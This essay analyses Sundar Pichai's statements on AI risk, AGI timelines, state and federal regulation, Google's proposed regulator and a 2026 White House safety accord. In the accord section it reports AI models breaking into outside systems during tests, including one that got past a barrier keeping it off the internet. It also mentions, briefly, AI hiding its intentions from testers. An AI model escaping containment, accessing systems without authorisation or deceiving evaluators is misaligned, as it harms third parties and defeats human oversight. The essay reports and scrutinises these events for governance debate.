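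Even so, it would be wrong to report that Pichai has a high p(doom). The term normally means a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe after allowing for whatever people will do. Pichai thought the underlying risk, the chance of catastrophe if people make no special effort to prevent it, was high, but he hoped that human effort would make the actual chance much lower.

### Does danger reduce itself?

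In Pichai's self-modulating argument, the remaining risk is the underlying risk minus the share people remove. He claims that people remove a larger share when the danger is greater. The numbers below are invented to test this idea, and neither Pichai nor Fridman used them.

| Underlying risk | Risk as people see it | Share they remove | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | one fifth | 8% |
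| 50% | 50% | nine tenths | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | one fifth | 40% |

The argument works in the first two rows, where the more dangerous world ends up slightly safer because its people try much harder. But they must remove more than 84% of a 50% risk to get it below the 8% that remains in the first row. If they removed 60%, three times the share removed in the first row, a 20% risk would remain. Pichai claimed only that people would "make more progress" against a greater danger, which could be true even if the world became less safe.

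The danger in the third row is as great as in the second, but people mistake it for a small one, and the remaining risk is eight times higher. People respond to the danger they perceive, so the argument works only if they recognise the danger early enough to act. The argument can even be self-defeating, because someone who hears that humanity always rises to the occasion has less reason to do anything.

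People also have to act together, a difficulty Pichai raised in 2023 when he objected to a pause. Each company can agree that the danger is high and still see no point in slowing down first.

Pichai had used similar reasoning about electricity a few weeks earlier. In a May 2025 interview for the All-In podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), David Friedberg asked what would happen if the United States fell far behind China in generating power. Pichai said that America had always met such moments, and that if it was falling short, "the conversations will get louder and louder till we meet the moment". This is plausible for electricity, because a shortage shows up early, in delayed data centres and higher bills, and, as Pichai pointed out, the technologies to fix it already exist. But nobody has a proven method for controlling an AI system much more capable than its makers, and such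 a system might give little warning before it did something irreversible.

The best reply on Pichai's side is that warnings may well come first, in the form of smaller accidents or AI systems behaving badly in tests. Each incident would bring people's view of the risk closer to the truth. In the invented example, a warning that moved people from the third row to the second in time would cut the remaining risk from 40% to 5%. Not everyone would have to cooperate, because only a few companies and governments can build the most powerful models. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

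This is a good reason to think that coordination is possible, though the ozone case was easier. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, and the ozone layer did not behave differently when scientists measured it. If an AI system hid its intentions during testing, people would not get the warning that the reply depends on, so Google's February addition to its safety framework is relevant here.

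Fridman did not press for a number. He praised the answer and added that people should also consider the probability of doom *without* AI, since AI might help prevent wars and other disasters. Pichai agreed. It's a fair point, but settling the matter would require estimates of both probabilities, which neither man attempted.

### AGI "slightly after" 2030

Fridman also asked whether AGI, which he took to mean roughly the level of a human expert in most major fields, might arrive by 2030. Pichai thought it would come "slightly after that". He said the systems of the time could do remarkable things and then fail to count the letters in a word, and he called them "artificial jagged intelligence", a term he credited to the researcher Andrej Karpathy. As in 2023, he thought the AGI label mattered little, and he expected people to be dealing with the technology's consequences, good and bad, "in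 a big way by 2030".

At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that same week, he sounded less sure. When Emily Chang asked whether the industry might never reach AGI, Pichai replied, "it's entirely possible", according to a transcript by The Singju Post (2025). He expected a lot more progress but thought the technology might hit a temporary plateau. About whether the industry was on a certain path to AGI, he said, "I don't think anyone can say for sure." As an example, he said a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo had needed many years.

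These answers are compatible, since a person can have a best guess about when something will happen and still doubt that it will. The industry grew more confident over the following year. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

Chang also said Anthropic's Dario Amodei had forecast the loss of half of all white-collar jobs within five years, though he had been talking about entry-level jobs. Pichai said people should take such concerns "super seriously" and think about retraining and "new social safety nets". But he doubted the number, saying that similar predictions about automation over the previous 20 years had not quite come true. He was a little more open to new law on deepfakes, and said society might eventually need rules like those against financial fraud.

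### Whether to trust AI's answers

In November 2025, Pichai told the BBC that AI models were "prone to errors" and that people should "not blindly trust everything they say" (*Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*, BBC).

Roger Montti objected that this made Pichai sound more hostile to AI than he was. The longer extracts in Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Information Ecosystem Is Richer Than AI* show that Pichai was explaining that AI is one source among many, and that people should also rely on search engines, journalists, teachers and doctors. But the BBC's headline is close to what he said, and he made a more striking admission in the longer version. When the interviewer asked whether all this investment had made information less reliable, Pichai replied that if people built AI systems to stand alone and relied only on those, "that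 would be true".

His remedy was partly another Google product, Search, which he said people use because it is "more grounded in providing accurate information". This advice was weaker than it would have been a few years earlier, because Google had been adding its Gemini chatbot to Search since May, and someone checking an AI's answer there may now find another AI's answer.

Pichai admitted to the BBC that there was some tension between developing AI quickly and building safeguards. He said Google dealt with it by being "bold and responsible at the same time" and was moving fast because "our consumers are demanding it". In 2020 he had warned against leaving the use of AI to market forces. In 2025 he was talking about pace rather than use, but he gave consumer demand, which is a market force, as a reason to move fast.

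The BBC also asked Pichai about Elon Musk's old fear that DeepMind could create an AI "dictatorship". He said that "no one company should own a technology as powerful as AI", and that with so many companies building it, the world was far from that. Competition does protect against a monopoly, but it also makes other risks from AI harder to control, since Pichai gave it in 2023 as the reason for not pausing development.

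### A thousand state bills

On 30 November 2025, Pichai again discussed fragmented rules on Fox News Sunday, saying that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through American state legislatures. He asked "how do you cope with those varied regulations" and how American companies could compete with China, which was moving fast. He thought the country needed both innovation and guardrails, and that this was "better done at the national level", according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*.

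The number is accurate but misleading. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published nine days before the interview, counted 1,136 AI bills in that year's state sessions, 136 of which had become law. Many of the bills had little to do with companies like Google. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies, about one for every 44 bills introduced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI.

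Even 26 laws could be a burden if they conflicted, and a single strict law in California can affect a company everywhere. Pichai could have supported his objection by citing two state laws that a company cannot obey at the same time, or by estimating the cost of compliance, but he did neither in the remarks Fox Business reported. The most relevant new law was California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed in September, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Google was already publishing such a plan voluntarily.

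The argument about China has more support. In May, Pichai had told Friedberg that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made him and others "adjust our priors", because China was closer to the frontier than most people had assumed. But when he discussed what America had to fix to compete, he talked about electricity, building permits and a shortage of electricians, and did not mention state AI laws. China also regulates its own companies, with binding rules for public chatbots since 2023.

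Congress could set a minimum national standard and let states go further, or it could forbid states to add their own rules, which is called federal preemption. Only preemption would end the variation that Pichai complained about. It would protect the public only if the national rules were strict enough, and he did not describe them. In the same interview he called for countries to cooperate "so that we don't weaponize these technologies against each other", ten months after Google had dropped its pledge on weapons.

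Pichai entered the debate nine days after *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) reported that the president's party was divided over the issue. In December, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the president's campaign against state rules by saying that 50 different regimes would be hardest on "small companies and startups" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025). That is a better argument than Pichai's, since a new company cannot afford the lawyers that Google can, but it also gives Google less reason to object on its own behalf.

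The House passed a measure to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it, and two later attempts at preemption also failed. In a March 2026 framework, the White House again urged Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. A month later, Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) counted three attempts at preemption, all unsuccessful.

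## 2026: self-improving AI, calls to slow down and the White House accord

On 19 February 2026 Pichai spoke at the opening of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting. Google published the prepared text as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026). He said the world was "on the cusp of hyperprogress" and of discoveries that could help emerging economies catch up, but that this outcome was "neither guaranteed nor automatic."

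In the speech, that sentence is about whether poorer countries will share in AI's benefits, though quoted alone it sounds like a warning about dangerous AI. Pichai's section on responsibility covered access to computing power and internet connections, training for workers whose jobs AI would change, and tools such as SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. He did not mention hacking, weapons or losing control of AI, although Google had added AI undermining human control to the risks in its safety framework a year earlier. Some of the duties he listed were also business plans, since Google was investing $15 billion in Indian infrastructure.

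He said governments had a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", but he named no rules or risks. He said more about governments as users of AI, and praised Uganda for using satellite images to decide where to extend electricity and Memphis for using scans from buses to find potholes. He asked technology companies to build products that make people more knowledgeable and productive, and companies of all sizes to adopt AI and train their staff, but none of these requests concerned safety.

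The speech suited the summit, whose declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, whereas the first summit's declaration in 2023 had focused heavily on safety. Two months after the speech, Pichai put his message to Americans in more national terms. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai's AI warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that America "must take the lead" and develop AI "boldly and responsibly so every American benefits".

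### Self-improving AI

In May, Pichai faced harder questions. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable AI, which then does the same. People worry that it could make progress too fast for anyone to check each new system properly.

Pichai recorded an interview with the Hard Fork podcast on 20 May, the day after Google held I/O, its annual developer conference. The transcript, in Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), is machine-made and has obvious errors, so the exact wording is a little uncertain. The interviewer asked whether the laboratories racing towards recursive self-improvement could do it safely, and whether Pichai could see it coming. He answered only the second part, saying that in the sense people usually mean, "I don't think we are there yet". He said that reaching it would bring "a next level of acceleration" and have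 many implications.

The interviewer then asked what the plan was for that moment. Pichai said any responsible laboratory approaching it would hold "a much broader conversation than an internal one", and added, "We all have to avoid race conditions". In programming, a race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which process finishes first, but Pichai probably meant the pressure on companies to beat one another.

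Pichai thought no company should handle self-improving AI alone, which fits his 2023 remark that how to align AI with human values was not for a company to decide. He gave hacking as an example of a danger that already called for companies and government to work together. He said the government needs to be prepared if a company finds a flaw that could affect a government agency.

But he did not say who would join the broader conversation or whether anyone in it could tell Google to stop. It is also hard to know when that conversation should begin. Pichai called AI's growing share of the work "a continuum", and said that Antigravity, Google's coding system, could build a simple operating system from scratch in about 12 hours, which he said would take a person thousands of hours. If the change is gradual, a company can always argue that it is still too early.

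Competition makes this harder. Pichai admitted that Google was "a bit behind" on long coding tasks and was working to catch up, because coding was "very foundational in everything we do". Coding is also the skill self-improving AI would need most. At I/O, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, described a virtuous cycle in which faster tools lead to better models, which in turn lead to faster tools, according to PPC Land (2026).

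Google's account of its progress changed during the autumn. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up from AI in its research, and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. By the standard Pichai set in May, Google should then have been consulting outsiders, or at least explaining why it was too early to do so. Pichai does not appear to have said publicly whether Google was consulting outsiders or considered it too early.

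### AGI and public anxiety

Pichai was more willing to talk about AGI than he had been in 2023. He told Hard Fork that he could not say whether it was three to five years away or five to ten, but that recent progress made him feel "it's on the closer side than not". This is close to his 2025 estimate of slightly after 2030. Hassabis had told the I/O audience that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". Pichai explained that Hassabis meant AGI would arrive by about 2030. He said that people building the technology should say so if they believed it, so that society could prepare.

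In the same answer he said that, as the head of one of the world's largest companies, "the language I choose to use might be different than other people". The mild wording of his public statements may partly reflect his position, so it is weak evidence of whether he privately thinks the risk is small or large.

When asked about a New York Times poll in which about 16% of people called AI mostly good and 35% mostly bad, Pichai said people were "rightfully" anxious. He saw "something healthy about this dialogue" because democracies need citizens to make their preferences known. In an interview with The Verge's Decoder podcast, summarised by PPC Land, he also rejected the idea that better marketing would solve the problem. In Paris the year before, he had said that every generation has such fears and is usually wrong. He still thought many forecasts about jobs were too dire, and argued that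 radiologists would need AI just to keep up with the growing number of scans.

### Early access and a proposed regulator

That same month, Google agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced AI, early access to its models. This access lets officials look for dangers and prepare for them, but does not by itself let them stop a release.

Pichai was expected at the White House for the signing of an executive order on AI, so the Hard Fork interviewer asked him whether the government should see models before release and sign off on them. Pichai wanted to wait for the details but thought the administration's approach was "prudent", provided it did not "overly slow things down". He added that the balance might shift as the technology advanced. He didn't say whether officials should be able to refuse approval.

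The order came at the start of June, when several proposals for federal law were already circulating. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a plan from OpenAI and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Google set out its position in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026). The paper is a company document, not a statement by Pichai, but it repeats his line that AI is "too important not to regulate" and ends its summary by calling missed benefits "the greatest risk of all".

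Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. AI companies would fund it and sit on its board with independent directors, and a federal agency would supervise it. Google modeled the proposal partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American brokers.

Under the plan, each developer of a frontier model would publish a safety framework stating which levels of risk it would act on and how. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a significantly new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. It would also give the government early access to models with unprecedented capabilities in areas sensitive for national security. Once the FARO had settled on technical standards, auditors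 could also test the models.

This was far more specific than anything Pichai had proposed. It also placed duties on the developers of powerful models, regardless of how people used the models. Google had opposed a California bill in 2024 that did the same. The paper was less critical of state laws than Pichai had been on Fox News. Google said that it had supported some of them and that the federal government should take the lead only on matters of national security.

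The early version of the plan has a weakness, since the auditor would compare a company's conduct with rules the company had written itself. A developer with a lax framework could pass. Google also wanted the audit reports to stay confidential, which is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but the public could not then tell a good report from a bad one.

### The calls to slow down

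By late summer, AI models had hacked real systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without authorisation during tests, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), one OpenAI model got round a barrier meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the organisations that the models attacked never noticed (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026).

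In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development, and Hassabis supported the idea. At the end of the month, a day after OpenAI halted the release of a new model, Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported the remark in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

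Pichai does not appear to have said publicly whether he agreed. Hassabis's support does not show that Pichai did, since Hassabis had also signed the 2023 extinction statement and Pichai had not.

Pichai's silence is notable because the calls to slow down partly met an objection he had raised in 2023, when he asked what Google would achieve by pausing if its competitors carried on. Three years later, the leaders of three competitors were saying they wanted to go slower. He had also said that a pause needed government involvement, which was no closer. On 29 September, President Trump promised never to "stifle" a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

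### The White House accord

Later that day, Trump hosted the companies' leaders for lunch at the White House and signed an agreement with them. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

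The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not limited to AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits":

- Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
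- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies will carry out the steps regardless.

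The accord's text, as reported by Webindia123, sets no deadlines for the companies' promises, including the appointment of an auditor. It also does not require a company to hold back a model while repairing a fault. PYMNTS notes that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Trump called it "morally binding". He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reported that he had not decided on its members or powers.

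Speaking briefly to reporters after the lunch, Pichai called the event "historic and consequential" and said that AI had extraordinary benefits. "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks," he said, adding that Trump had asked the industry to step up. IANS also paraphrased him as comparing the new processes to the financial controls that large corporations use.

The comparison fits the accord's design well. American public companies have the same layers for their accounts, but law and stock exchange rules require those layers.

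| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in company accounts | What law or exchange rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Controls on financial reporting | Managers must assess them every year and publish the result |
| Internal checking team | Internal audit department | The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have one |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Outside accounting firm | The firm's opinion is public, and a regulator inspects the firm |
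| Independent board committee | Audit committee | A company without one can lose its stock market listing |

An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can also go to prison. Congress added much of this in 2002, after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron already had an outside auditor and an audit committee, and the accounting profession had largely policed itself. This history is a reason to doubt that the accord's layers will be enough without a regulator.

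Financial auditors also have detailed standards. There is much less agreement about what makes an AI model safe, so two competent evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model. Deutscher mentions one attempt to fill the gap, an audit standard from the start-up AIUC. Google's June paper had named the board that oversees company auditors as a template for AI. Pichai must have known what the comparison left out, but a short statement outside the White House was not a good place to explain it.

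### Judgments of the accord

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said the whole industry could agree on it (IANS, 2026, *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence*). Calling the accord a start is a fair defence of it, because six competitors had endorsed outside scrutiny and a later law could build on the structure.

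Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public suffers the consequences when developers race. Rugaber and colleagues, who collected these views, also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

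According to IANS, Trump argued that companies could police themselves because a failure would damage their business and reputation. That gives companies a motive to avoid accidents that customers notice, but less reason to protect outsiders, such as the organisations that never realised a model had broken in. Pichai had written in 2020 that market forces were not enough. His company's proposal in June, with a federal agency behind it, answers Pascal's objection better than the accord Pichai signed in September.

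### Paris and Congress

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn one another of serious incidents. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, The Next Web reported.

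Google does not appear to have given a reason for not signing. Signing would have committed it to little, since the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American government's absence also explains little, because it did not deter the other American companies. Pichai had twice held up the Paris climate accord as the model for governing AI, so he might have been expected to welcome even a weak international text.

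Three weeks later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That estimate supports what Pichai said in 2023 about one company pausing alone, and is also an argument for companies to slow down together. Pichai does not appear to have responded to Amodei, or to a statement Altman made the same day.

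By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

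Google's June paper shares some ideas with these bills, including a federal role and regular checks on developers. But Google wanted companies to vouch for their own models before release, while Schiff would make them wait for permission. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so companies would still face the differences between states that Pichai had complained about a year earlier. Neither he nor Google appears to have publicly supported or opposed any of the three bills.
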